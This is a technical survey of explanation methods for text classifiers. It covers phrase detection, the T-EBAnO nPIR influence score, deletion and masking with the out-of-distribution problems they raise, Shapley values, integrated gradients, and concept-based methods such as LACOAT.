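The method recovered about 1,800 sequences for Llama 2 from 500 Wikipedia articles, including "North Dakota" and "Czech Republic". Of these, 45% were multi-token names or words, but the method found less than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the recovered sequences were such names or words. Llama 3 has a vocabulary four times as large, so it splits fewer words, and its list contains longer expressions such as "gold medalists" and "thank you for your understanding". The list also contains fragments like "an unincorpor". Nobody has a list of the model's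 true units, so an odd entry could be a real unit or a mistake.

Besides erasure, the score also measures changes in how easily the tokens before a span can be read. If those tokens become neither easier nor harder to read, a two-token span can score at most 2/5, or 0.4. But "storm", which Llama 2 splits into two tokens, scored 0.72, so the tokens before it must have become easier to read between layers 1 and 9, and this contributed much of the score.

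A follow-up paper, *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025), gives stronger evidence that models use whole units. It reports two kinds of attention heads, the separate components of an attention layer, that help a model copy earlier text. One kind copies one token at a time, and the other attends to the end of a multi-token word and copies the whole word. Disabling the whole-word heads in Llama 2 made it worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms, but not at copying text exactly. Disabling enough of the token-by-token heads made it paraphrase sentences it was supposed to copy.

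Most of this work concerns words and names, but idioms may also have detectable effects. *Anatomy of an Idiom* (Gomes, 2025) reports attention heads that are active across different idioms, and stronger attention between an idiom's tokens. A model may represent a phrase that is neither a name nor an idiom, such as "not as good as expected", without any erasure. These methods also suit decoders better than BERT, which need not collect a unit at its last token.

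### Cutting where neighbouring vectors differ

A third approach assumes that words in the same phrase have more similar vectors than words on either side of a phrase boundary. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (2017) introduced a number for each pair of adjacent words, called syntactic distance, and trained a model to produce it. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pre-trained Language Models Aware of Phrases?*, instead calculated it directly from existing models such as BERT and GPT-2:

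*d*ⱼ = distance between the vectors of word *j* and word *j* + 1

The largest distance gives the first cut, and the same rule then divides each part. Suppose the distances in the example sentence are as follows:

The –1– acting –5– was –4– not –3– as –1– good –2– as –1– expected

The first cut separates "The acting" from the rest, and the second isolates "not as good as expected". Later cuts divide that phrase into "not", "as good" and "as expected". The cuts produce a tree, so the user still has to choose a level, but the tree contains only seven of the 28 spans of two or more words in an eight-word sentence.

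Kim and colleagues also compared the words' attention patterns instead of their vectors. They describe the method as needing no training, but they used sentences with known grammatical trees to choose the layer and distance measure. English phrases tend to branch to the right, so a method that ignores the vectors and always branches right would find some correct phrases. Kim and colleagues include that baseline, and any test of finding phrases by vector distance needs it.

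In *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025) built a similar rule into a new language model, H-Net. It reads raw bytes, compares learned versions of neighbouring vectors, and starts a new chunk wherever their cosine similarity is zero or less. They argue that similarity falls when the context changes. H-Net learned sensible boundaries, with chunks of about five bytes, roughly the length of a short word.

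*SOMBRERO* (2026) offers another explanation for why the cosine rule helps. Random vectors with many coordinates have cosines near zero, so the boundary scores all start near the threshold, which makes training more stable. If that is the reason, H-Net's success is weak evidence that dissimilar neighbouring vectors mark phrase boundaries in other models.

A user who mainly wants readable spans can use a grammatical parser instead of the vectors. The parser would probably mark "not as good as expected" as a phrase, but it can't show whether the classifier treats those words as a unit.

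### Finding spans by their joint effect

The remaining approach starts from the prediction and treats words as a unit if they interact. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities:

| Text | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| The plot is not good | 0.95 |
| The plot is good | 0.05 |
| The plot is not | 0.60 |
| The plot is | 0.50 |

Adding "good" to "The plot is" lowers the probability by 0.45, and adding "not" raises it by 0.10. If these effects added up, the probability for "The plot is not good" would be 0.15. It is actually 0.95, so the words interact strongly.

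The deletion formula for interaction gives the same amount with a minus sign:

*I*(not, good) = Δ(both) − Δ(not) − Δ(good) = 0.45 − 0.90 − 0.35 = −0.80

The minus sign here means that the two words together support the label more than their separate effects predict. For "awful" and "bad", which could replace each other, the sign was positive. Many papers reverse the sign, so it is worth checking which convention a paper uses before comparing results.

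Using probabilities can also create an interaction that isn't in the classifier's scores. Suppose the gap between the negative and positive scores starts at zero, and "awful" and "bad" each add exactly 3 to it. The probability of the negative class is 0.50 with neither word, 0.953 with one and 0.998 with both. The formula gives an interaction of 0.41, only because probabilities can't exceed 1. Using the score gap correctly gives zero. For "not good", the score gap still gives a large interaction, −5.5, so that result doesn't depend on using probabilities.

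In a 200-word text, testing every pair of words up to four places apart takes 991 runs: one for the full text, 200 for single words and 790 for pairs. In "not as good as expected", that range covers "not" and "good" as well as "not" and "expected".

Hierarchical explanations use interactions to build longer spans. Agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), from 2019, starts with single words and merges neighbours into phrases. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduced HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. HEDGE averages the interaction over different selections of the surrounding words.

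*Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes an LSTM that misclassified a text containing "never fails". HEDGE's explanation showed that the LSTM had not captured the interaction between the two words. ACD's explanation did not show this.

Both methods consider only adjacent segments. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification Without Connecting Rules* (2022) drops that restriction and compares the methods by how far the prediction falls when the most important words are removed. Its method averaged 62.8, against 54.7 for HEDGE and 47.9 for ACD. LIME, a popular method that scores words separately, reached 56.2, so a hierarchy of adjacent spans gave no advantage on this measure. However, the measure only tests how well a method finds important words, not whether its phrases are sensible. *PE* (2024) describes the unrestricted method as slow.

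SPEX can find interactions between words anywhere in the text, but it needs tens of thousands of runs, and Kang and colleagues warn that it can fail if many combinations matter. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, 2025) needs only about a tenth as many runs. It relies on the fact that when a large set of words interacts in a language model, smaller sets within it usually interact too. ProxySPEX trains decision trees to predict the model's responses to masked texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. It reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than methods that score features separately.

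The result is a list of interacting words, which may again be scattered across the text. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that such lists can be slow to read. If the words are close together, a user can display the shortest span that contains them, such as "not as good" for "not" and "good".

### Comparing the approaches

| Approach | Cost for a 200-word text | Access needed | What makes the span a unit |
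|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging vectors | One run | Inner-layer vectors | Whatever method proposed the span |
| Token erasure | One run, after training six probes | Inner-layer vectors | The model's representation |
| Distance between neighbours | One run | Vectors or attention | The model's representation, if the cuts beat a simple baseline |
| Parser | No runs of the classifier | None | Grammar, which suits the reader |
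| Interactions between nearby words | 991 runs | Output only | The effect on the prediction |
| SPEX | Tens of thousands of runs | Output only | The effect on the prediction |
| ProxySPEX | Thousands of runs | Output only | The effect on the prediction |

Each probe for token erasure takes six to eight hours to train on one graphics card, but a user only has to train the probes once per model.

A model can represent a span as a unit even if the span doesn't affect the prediction. In a film review, for example, "North Dakota" may have a single representation but no influence on the label. Conversely, "not" and "good" can interact strongly in their effect on the prediction even if their vectors show no sign of a unit. Interaction is therefore more relevant evidence for explaining a prediction.

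A parser and an interaction test work well together. The parser proposes a readable phrase, such as "not as good as expected", and the test checks whether "not" and "good" interact within it. If they do, the explanation can show the whole phrase. If they don't, as with "never fails" in the LSTM, it should show the words separately, because joining them would hide the model's mistake.

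## Measuring how much a group of words affects the outcome

Clustering and phrase-finding only produce candidate groups of words. T-EBAnO then tests each group by changing its words, and the result depends on both the classifier and how the method changes the words.

### Deletion, masking and substitution

There are several ways to take "awful" and "bad" out of the film review:

| Change | Resulting text |
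|---|---|
| Deletion | This film was very. I have never seen such a movie. |
| Masking | This film was very ___. I have never seen such a ___ movie. |
| Antonyms | This film was very nice. I have never seen such a good movie. |
| Neutral words | This film was very long. I have never seen such a quiet movie. |

Deletion is the simplest method because it needs no replacement words. But it shortens the text, shifts the later words to new positions and often breaks the grammar. It can also reverse the meaning, as when deleting "not" from "not good" leaves "good".

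Masking replaces each word in the group with a placeholder, which preserves the text's length and word order. BERT has a mask token that can serve as the placeholder, because it was originally trained partly to guess hidden words. One variant of masking sets the word's embedding to zero, and another stops other positions from attending to the word.

Ventura and colleagues tried replacing words with antonyms as well as deleting them. Replacing the two adjectives in the film review gave an influence score of 0.999, compared with 0.998 for deleting them. For the verbs, the tool turned "was" into "differ" and "have" into "lack", and the score was 0.000. Many words have no antonym, others have several, and a news article about sport has no opposite topic. They therefore used deletion in all their main experiments.

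Replacing a word with its antonym also measures something different from deleting it. Suppose "awful" adds 3 to the gap between the classifier's negative and positive scores, and "nice" subtracts 3. Deleting "awful" lowers the gap by 3, but replacing it with "nice" lowers the gap by 6. Half of that change comes from "nice", which was never in the review.

### The nPIR score

T-EBAnO's influence score is the normalized Perturbation Influence Relation, or nPIR. If *p* is the label's probability for the original text and *q* its probability for the changed text, then

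*x* = (*p* − *q*) × (*p*/*q* + *q*/*p*)

nPIR = *x* / (1 + |*x*|)

The first factor of *x* is the fall in probability. The second factor is at least 2 and becomes large when one probability is many times the other. The last step, called softsign, maps the result into the range from −1 to 1. Swapping *p* and *q* changes only the sign of the score, which was not true of the earlier score for images.

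For a label that starts at 0.99, the formula gives:

| *q* | Fall in probability | *x* | nPIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 0.56 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.49 | 1.22 | 0.55 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 97.03 | 0.99 |

A group's score can reach 0.5, the threshold for an informative group, without changing the label, because a two-label classifier still predicts "negative" at a probability of 0.56. The new label is therefore worth reporting next to the score.

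The ratio gives very small probabilities a lot of weight. A fall from 0.1 to 0.001 scores 0.91, slightly more than a fall from 0.99 to 0.1, which scores 0.90. The starting probability can be this low when a user asks about a label that the classifier rejected, but not for the predicted label when there are only two labels, since its probability starts at 0.5 or more.

A more common problem is that nPIR is close to zero for words that count against a confident prediction. A probability of 0.99 can rise by only 0.01, so nPIR can't go below −0.02. Suppose a negative review contains one word that adds 3 to the score gap and another that subtracts 3. The first word gets an nPIR of 0.24 and the second gets −0.02, so the second would look irrelevant. The change in the score gap shows that the two effects are equally large.

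### Choosing which group to show

T-EBAnO tests hundreds of groups but shows the user the one with the highest selection score:

selection score = 0.6 × nPIR + 0.4 × (1 − share of the text's tokens in the group)

Negative results count as zero. For the nine-token sentence about a movie that "positively surprised me", the best groups were:

- with two clusters, a group of three tokens: 0.6 × 0.990 + 0.4 × 6/9 = 0.861
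- with three clusters, a group of two tokens: 0.6 × 0.999 + 0.4 × 7/9 = 0.911

The smaller group wins. Nearly all of its advantage comes from its size, because the two groups are almost equally influential.

The score rewards small size even in groups with no influence. A single irrelevant word in a 200-word text scores 0.4 × 199/200, or almost 0.4, which is more than the 0.38 scored by a group that has an nPIR of 0.3 and covers half the text. When nothing in a text has much influence, as in many clean comments, the selection can therefore favour a tiny group with none. Users should check the nPIR separately before treating the selected group as an explanation.

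Ventura and colleagues tested other weights on 512 news articles, using a BERT model that classifies them by topic. The two weights always add up to 1.

| Weight on nPIR | Mean nPIR of the selected group | Mean share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.31 | 11% |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 15% |
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 24% |
| 0.6 | 0.61 | 25% |
| 0.7 | 0.64 | 29% |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 31% |

They chose 0.6, but they acknowledge that no value was clearly best and that 0.4 also looks good. The poor result at 0.2 follows from the formula. At that weight, a group with a perfect nPIR of 1 scores lower than a single irrelevant word once the group covers more than about a quarter of the text, which can't happen at 0.6.

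T-EBAnO can select only groups that the clustering formed, whatever weighting is used. It showed {was, awful, bad, movie} for the film review because the clustering never formed {awful, bad}, which is smaller and more influential.

### Necessary and sufficient groups

Deleting {was, awful, bad, movie} from the film review gave a score of 0.984, while deleting the whole first sentence, which contains "awful", gave 0.000. The two results are compatible because deletion tests whether a group is necessary, meaning the prediction changes without it. A group is sufficient if the prediction stays the same without the rest of the text.

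The second sentence, "I have never seen such a bad movie", was sufficient for the negative label, so the first, "This film was very awful", was unnecessary. Ventura and colleagues conclude that the first sentence "does not justify the model outcome alone", but their test can't show that because it didn't give BERT the first sentence by itself. If BERT also labelled that sentence negative, each sentence would be sufficient and neither would be necessary.

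Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, use a standard pair of measures for the two properties:

comprehensiveness = p(label | text) − p(label | text without the group)

sufficiency = p(label | text) − p(label | the group alone)

A necessary group has high comprehensiveness. Confusingly, a sufficient group has a low sufficiency score, because the probability hardly falls when all other words are removed. nPIR is a rescaled form of comprehensiveness.

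T-EBAnO also incidentally tests sufficiency when there are two clusters, because deleting one leaves only the other. In the nine-token sentence, deleting the cluster of three tokens gave a score of 0.990, so that cluster was necessary. Deleting the other six tokens gave a score of 0.001, so the same three tokens were also sufficient. Running the classifier once more, on the selected group alone, would extend this check to every explanation.

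A group can pass that check and still fail if the other words change differently. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (La Malfa, Zbrzezny and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for finding the smallest set of words that guarantees the prediction while the embeddings of all the other words vary within fixed limits. These limits can be set by drawing a box around each word's nearest neighbours in the embedding space. Verification software either proves that no change within the limits alters the prediction or produces a counterexample. Anchors, an older method, only estimates the probability that the prediction stays the same under random changes. In the paper's tests, the words Anchors selected often failed to guarantee the prediction.

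The same approach gives a strict test of necessity. If no set without the director's name can guarantee the prediction, some permitted change to the name alone alters it, which is a sign of bias. However, finding a guaranteed set takes a lot of computation, and the guarantee is useless when the permitted changes are too large. For the review "the gorgeously elaborate continuation of the lord of the rings", letting each embedding vary by just 0.1 meant that only the whole review could guarantee the prediction. The experiments used texts of up to 100 words and networks much simpler than BERT.

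### Text unlike the training data

Deleting "awful" and "bad" from the film review switched BERT's prediction from negative to strongly positive. The probability of "negative" started at 0.99, and an nPIR of 0.998 means that it fell to about 0.002. If deletion only removed evidence, as it is supposed to, the probability should have ended up near 0.5. One possible reason it fell further is that "I have never seen such a movie" reads like praise. Another is that "This film was very." is unlike anything in the training data, so BERT's output for it may be arbitrary.

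The review that changed label when it lost two instances of "there" has the same ambiguity. The deletion scored 0.651, corresponding to a fall from 0.99 to about 0.37. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that BERT relied on the word, but the deletion also damaged two sentences. One of them, "Despite its downfalls there is enough to make it interesting", became "Despite its downfalls is enough to make it interesting". The broken grammar may have caused the change, in which case "there" was not a reason for the original label in any useful sense.

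In the same review, deleting one complete sentence, which leaves the others intact, also changed the label. This suggests that the prediction was fragile, which gives some support to the researchers' distrust of it, but it doesn't show that "there" was the cause. With a fragile prediction and about 250 explanations per film review, some odd deletion was likely to change the label.

Further tests could distinguish between the two interpretations. A user could rewrite the sentences grammatically without "there", or delete other pairs of function words. If the label changes only when "there" is missing, whether or not the sentence is grammatical, BERT probably relied on the word. If deleting many other pairs also changes the label, removing "there" has no special effect.

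Researchers call such inputs out-of-distribution. Hase and colleagues object to them because a model's response to unfamiliar text depends heavily on random factors in training, such as the starting values of its parameters. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data. The more common objection is that nobody can tell whether the prediction changed because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, since changing the words still changed the prediction.

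Their example is a BERT model trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Masking the word always leaves a lone mask token, an input that never occurred in that training. Suppose two training runs both give "awful" a probability of 0.95 for negative, but one gives the mask token 0.30 and the other 0.80. The influence of "awful" is then 0.65 in the first model and 0.15 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

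Hase and colleagues tested which way of removing tokens disturbs a model least. They trained ten copies each of BERT and the related model RoBERTa on two tasks, then removed 20, 50 or 80% of the tokens at random and measured accuracy. Accuracy was highest when they replaced the tokens with mask tokens or blocked attention to them. Deleting the tokens was up to 4.7 percentage points worse than blocking attention, and setting their embeddings to zero was up to 10.5 points worse than using mask tokens. Averaging the predictions over plausible replacement words was often more than 10 points worse than the best method. This last difference may have little to do with unfamiliarity, because plausible words can themselves be evidence for the wrong label.

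### Making the changed text familiar

Hase and colleagues address this problem by also training the classifier on incomplete texts, adding a copy of every training example with 50 to 95% of its tokens removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 points on average, while accuracy on incomplete ones rose by up to 22.9 points. The differences between deletion, masking and the other methods of removing tokens almost disappeared.

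This training also made influential groups harder to find. In a task with yes/no questions about a passage, the researchers searched at random for the sets of tokens whose removal did the most damage. Removing the sets they found lowered the probability by an average of 56 points in ordinary models but only 32 points in the retrained ones. Unfamiliar text evidently makes it easier to find deletions with large effects. T-EBAnO also searches through many deletions in ordinarily trained classifiers, so its high scores may be inflated in the same way.

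Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) refined the idea in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* by masking a randomly chosen share of the tokens, from 0 to 100%, in half of each training batch. Across 16 datasets, this didn't reduce performance on unmasked texts. When they masked every token, ordinarily trained models did worse than always guessing the most common label, but the new models matched that baseline. The method suits models that already have a mask token. It has to be applied before the classifier goes into use, because applying it afterwards produces a different classifier, whose explanations may not hold for the original.

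A cheaper remedy leaves the classifier alone and corrects its outputs. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, define missingness bias as the shift in how often a model predicts each label once parts of its inputs are missing. If *z* is the list of scores for the labels, their method MCal replaces it with

corrected scores = *Wz* + *b*

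MCal fits *W* and *b* so that predictions on incomplete inputs match the original predictions as closely as possible. With two labels, *W* and *b* contain only six numbers in total. The MCal paper recommends fitting a separate correction for each share of missing words, because the bias varies with that share. In medical tests that included questions for a Llama model, MCal was competitive with retraining and sometimes better. It can correct a general drift towards "positive", but it can't detect when a particular deletion has left a sentence that sounds like praise.

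Masking is more doubtful for decoder-only models. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) masks "green" in "He is a green hand" and describes the result as free of out-of-distribution artefacts. This can be true only if the model has learned to treat the placeholder as missing information. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) report that masking makes these models produce degenerate outputs, so they compare two alternatives, deleting words and replacing them with words from other texts.

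In their worked example, a model gives "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and an empty text 0.50. The explanation being tested is the pair of words "gorgeous" and "seductive". Deleting the other words lowers the probability to 0.72, which preserves 79% of the original margin over the empty text. Filling the gaps instead gives "gorgeous a seductive an", with a probability of 0.61, which preserves only 39%. The filled text is hardly more natural than the shortened one, so 39% is not necessarily the better measure.

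The choice between deletion and filling can reverse a conclusion. Basu and Chakraborty measured how often an explanation's words preserved the prediction better than random words did. For Llama 3.2, on a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the figure was 86% with deletion and 43% with filling. On film reviews, it was 71% with deletion and 92% with filling. They recommend reporting both results and treating agreement between them as stronger evidence.

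A language model can also write fluent replacements. In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to fill the gaps without changing any other word. The model tried to preserve the label in half the cases and to change it in the rest. The results are readable, but the new words add evidence of their own, deliberately so when the model was trying to change the label. The researchers tested the explanations against words that people had marked as important, which measures plausibility more directly than faithfulness.

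### LIME and Shapley values for groups

Deletion scores each group with all the others still in place, so it misses redundant evidence. Several methods instead average over many versions of the text. LIME, from 2016, creates versions with random words deleted and fits a simple formula to the classifier's outputs:

prediction ≈ constant + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + …

Each *z* is 1 if its word is present and 0 if it is missing, and each *w* is that word's influence. Versions closer to the original text get more weight in the fit. To score groups, a user can give each group a single *z*, so that all its words appear or disappear together.

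Suppose the hypothetical classifier gives 0.99 if a text contains "awful" or "bad", and 0.05 otherwise. If all four combinations of the two words are weighted equally, LIME gives each word an influence of 0.47, whereas deleting the words one at a time from a text that contains both gives each an influence of zero. But with these weights, LIME's fitted formula predicts a "probability" of 1.225 when both words are present, because adding their separate influences can't represent a rule that either word is enough. If the version with neither word gets almost no weight, both influences shrink towards zero.

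Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among cooperating players. SHAP, from 2017, is the best-known tool that applies them to predictions. The idea is to add the words one at a time, in every possible order, and average the change that each word makes. With the same classifier, whichever of "awful" and "bad" comes first raises the probability by 0.94 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.47. For *M* words, the value of word *j* is

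*φ*ⱼ = Σ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)]

The sum runs over every set *S* of the other words, |*S*| is the number of words in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction when only the words in *S* are known. The words' values always add up to the difference between the prediction with every word and the prediction with none.

For groups, a user can either add up the values of the single words or treat each group as one player. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, proved that the two agree if the groups are statistically independent and the prediction is a sum of parts that each depend on one group. Language rarely meets either condition. Suppose a classifier raises the probability of "negative" by 0.90 only if "waste", "of" and "time" all appear, and the groups are {waste, time} and {of}:

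| Measure | {waste, time} | {of} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Sum of single-word Shapley values | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| Shapley values with groups as players | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

All three rows are correct, but they measure different things. Deletion shows that the prediction depends on both groups. The sum gives each word an equal share, so larger groups get more credit, while the last row gives each group an equal share regardless of its size.

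Jullum and colleagues prefer to treat groups as players, partly because this takes much less computation. Exact values for 200 separate words would require 2²⁰⁰ versions of the text, while T-EBAnO's five parts of speech require only 32 and 14 clusters require 16,384. But many of those versions lack most of the text, so the unfamiliar-input problem is worse than for a single deletion. Jullum and colleagues define *v*(*S*) as the average prediction over realistic inputs that share the known features. This avoids broken inputs, but for text it requires a good model of which words could plausibly fill the gaps.

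### Integrated gradients for groups

Integrated gradients use the model's internal calculations instead of many altered texts. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one coordinate of an embedding changes slightly. On its own it can miss important features, because a confident classifier's output may be nearly flat around the actual text. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore add up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline *x*′, which stands for missing information, to the actual input *x*:

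IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

Here *F* is the model's output and *i* is one coordinate of one word's embedding. The scores for all coordinates add up exactly to *F*(*x*) − *F*(*x*′), a property called completeness. A word's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores, and a group's score is the sum of its words' scores.

That sum is the group's share of the credit, which can differ from the effect of deleting the group. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with inputs of 1 and 3 and baselines of zero. Integrated gradients assign all the credit to the first number because it is the smaller one at every point on the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Setting either number to zero reduces the output to zero, so deletion gives each number full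 credit. The researchers call the choice between integrated gradients and Shapley values "somewhat subjective".

They also argued that integrated gradients are the only method of their kind to satisfy certain reasonable rules. Other researchers found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) gave corrected sets of rules in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. Even with a valid uniqueness proof, users of the method still have to choose a baseline.

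For text, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a baseline of all zeros, while Hase and colleagues use mask tokens because their models handled those better. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that ordinary decoder-only models have never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. Its own model is trained on masked tokens at every position, so it learns to treat the mask embedding as missing information. The vectors halfway between a mask and a word still don't correspond to any real token, so a trained baseline reduces the problem of unfamiliar inputs but doesn't eliminate it.

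The calculation takes 20 to 300 steps and scores every word at once. A user can then add up the word scores in each of the 104 clusters of a 200-word text without running the classifier again, and use deletion and masking only on the few groups that look important.

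## Explaining a model across many texts

If "book" counts against a film in one review, a single explanation can't show whether the classifier treats the word that way in general. To find out, one can add up the local explanations of many texts, or cluster the inner-layer vectors of a whole corpus and use the clusters as features.

### Adding up local explanations

For each text, T-EBAnO takes the most influential word group, reduces the words to their dictionary forms, and credits each word with the nPIR of the whole group. A word's Global Absolute Influence (GAI) on a label is the total of these credits:

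GAI(label, word) = Σ max(0, nPIR of the group containing the word), summed over the texts with that label

Global Relative Influence (GRI) subtracts the word's influence on every other label:

GRI(label, word) = max(0, GAI(label, word) − Σ GAI(other label, word))

Suppose T-EBAnO has explained three reviews. Two are negative, with the groups {awful, film} at 0.9 and {book, film} at 0.6. One is positive, with {wonderful, film} at 0.8.

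| Word | GAI, negative | GAI, positive | GRI, negative | GRI, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| book | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| film | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 |
| wonderful | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

"Film" has the highest absolute influence on "negative" because it is in both negative groups. The relative score only partly corrects for this, since "film" still ranks above "book". The sample contains more negative reviews than positive ones, and a second positive review with {moving, film} at 0.7 would reduce the relative score of "film" to zero. Neither score adjusts for the number of texts per label, so a user should give T-EBAnO the same number of texts for each label.

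The subtraction lowers scores more when there are many labels. If "company" has a GAI of 5 for business news, 3 for technology and 3 for world news, its GRI is zero for all three, although its GAI is clearly highest for business.

Ventura and colleagues used these scores to look for bias. In the toxicity classifier, "woman", "black" and "gay" counted towards "toxic". In BERT, "book" counted towards a negative film review, probably because reviewers often complain that the book was better. The word could still count against a film when the reviewer liked both. The bias in the toxicity classifier is more serious, because a moderation tool with this bias could block harmless comments about women, black people or gay people.

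These totals are a reason to investigate, but they don't prove that the words themselves cause the predictions. If a toxic comment contains both "gay" and an insult, and k-means puts them in the same group, "gay" gets the group's full score even if only the insult affected the prediction. Placing "gay" in harmless sentences and comparing the results with "tall" or "Dutch" in the same position would show whether "gay" itself raises the toxicity score.

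Totals also merge a word's different uses. Yu and colleagues give the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. A GAI for "trump" would combine all of these, but contextual embeddings can separate them.

### Latent concepts

In *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022) clustered the contextual vectors of words from a whole corpus and treated each cluster as a latent concept. The verb "trump" and the name "Trump" can belong to different clusters. Some clusters matched familiar categories such as parts of speech, while others combined grammar and meaning in ways that no standard category covers.

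They used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every vector in its own cluster and repeatedly merges two clusters until the chosen number remains. Ward's criterion picks the merger that makes the clusters least looser. If clusters *A* and *B* contain *n*_A and *n*_B vectors with means *m*_A and *m*_B, merging them increases the total squared distance by

*n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B) × |*m*_A − *m*_B|²

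Unlike k-means, this method needs no random starting points. But it usually requires computing the distance between every pair of vectors, so the researchers had to limit the input. They ignored words that occurred fewer than five times and sampled at most 20 occurrences of each remaining word.

### LACOAT

LACOAT uses these clusters to explain single predictions. It has four modules:

1. ConceptDiscoverer clusters the training vectors of each layer into 400 or 600 concepts, depending on the task. It includes the classification token of each text, so some concepts consist of whole texts instead of words.
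2. PredictionAttributor applies integrated gradients to a new text and selects the highest-scoring tokens that together account for half of the total score.
3. ConceptMapper, a logistic regression, assigns the vector of each selected token to one of the concepts.
4. PlausiFyer sends ChatGPT the new text and examples from the concept, with a request to summarise what they have in common.

The prompt to ChatGPT leaves out the classifier's prediction. When Yu and colleagues included it, ChatGPT explained how the concept related to the predicted label whether or not the label was correct.

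One example resembles T-EBAnO's findings about identity terms. RoBERTa wrongly labelled a harmless comment with religious and cultural terms as toxic, and LACOAT assigned the comment to a concept full of insults. The researchers suspect that RoBERTa had learned to associate religion and culture with toxicity. The concept alone can't confirm this, because a vector in the late layers may be close to those of toxic examples only because the model has already classified the text as toxic.

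Concepts can also reveal differences between models that make the same prediction. Yu and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLM-R, a related multilingual model, to label parts of speech, then gave both the same sentence. Both predictions were correct, but RoBERTa's concept consisted mostly of units of measurement, while XLM-R's was a large mixture of words about finance and economics.

In the last layer, many concepts largely duplicate the model's prediction. On film reviews, 78% of BERT's concepts and 95% of RoBERTa's drew at least 90% of their members from texts with the same label. On judging whether one sentence follows from another, that share was 82% for RoBERTa but zero for BERT. BERT's clusters probably formed around other properties. The researchers suggest that BERT may not have captured the task, but it was 84% accurate, so the information must have been available somewhere in the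 model.

To find out whether the explanations help people, Yu and colleagues showed 50 of them to four annotators and combined their answers:

| Question | Answers for 50 explanations |
|---|---|
| Is the concept related to the text? | 48 yes, 2 no |
| Does the concept help you understand the prediction? | 44 helps, 6 neutral, 0 hinders |
| Does ChatGPT's summary help? | 17 helps, 29 neutral, 4 hinders |
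| Does the summary describe the concept accurately? | 22 yes, 28 no |

The concepts did much better than the summaries. When the model's prediction was wrong, only one summary in 22 helped. The others often failed because ChatGPT had found no relation between the text and the concept. The lack of a relation could warn a user that the prediction may be wrong, but the annotators mostly found such summaries unhelpful.

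In a separate comparison, annotators rated LACOAT at least as useful as two other methods in 89% of cases. The setup favoured LACOAT, because ties counted in its favour and annotators saw its concepts from three layers but only one layer from each of the other methods. Both studies measure plausibility, not faithfulness.

### Subtracting a concept

Yu and colleagues also tested whether RoBERTa depended on the concepts. They took its last-layer vector at the classification token, subtracted the mean vector of the most influential concept, and passed the result to the final classification step. As a control, they subtracted random vectors of the same length.

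| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Labels changed | Labels changed by random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentiment | 96.3% | 55.9% | 44.0% | 0.1% |
| Toxicity | 91.6% | 51.8% | 46.4% | 0.1% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 87.7% | 82.1% | 8.8% | 0.6% |

The concepts affected the sentiment and toxicity predictions far more than random vectors did, but this may be only because the concepts contained the label.

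Suppose the last-layer vector has two coordinates. One is the gap between the classifier's negative and positive scores, and the other distinguishes complaints about acting from complaints about plot. The concept "bad acting" has a mean of (3, 1), "dull plot" has a mean of (3, −1), and a review that criticises the acting is at (3, 0.9). Subtracting "bad acting" leaves (0, −0.1), while subtracting "dull plot" leaves (0, 1.9). Both subtractions reduce the gap to zero, although only "bad acting" describes the review.

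A classifier that has lost all information about the label gives every text the same answer. With two equally common labels, this changes half of its predictions, which is close to the 44% and 46% in the table. A better control would subtract a different concept with the same label. If predictions changed just as often, the result would not depend on the original concept's theme.

The third task fits this account less well. One label also dominated most of RoBERTa's concepts there, yet subtracting those concepts changed few predictions. Yu and colleagues suspect that the relevant information is spread over several concepts, because the task requires comparing two sentences.

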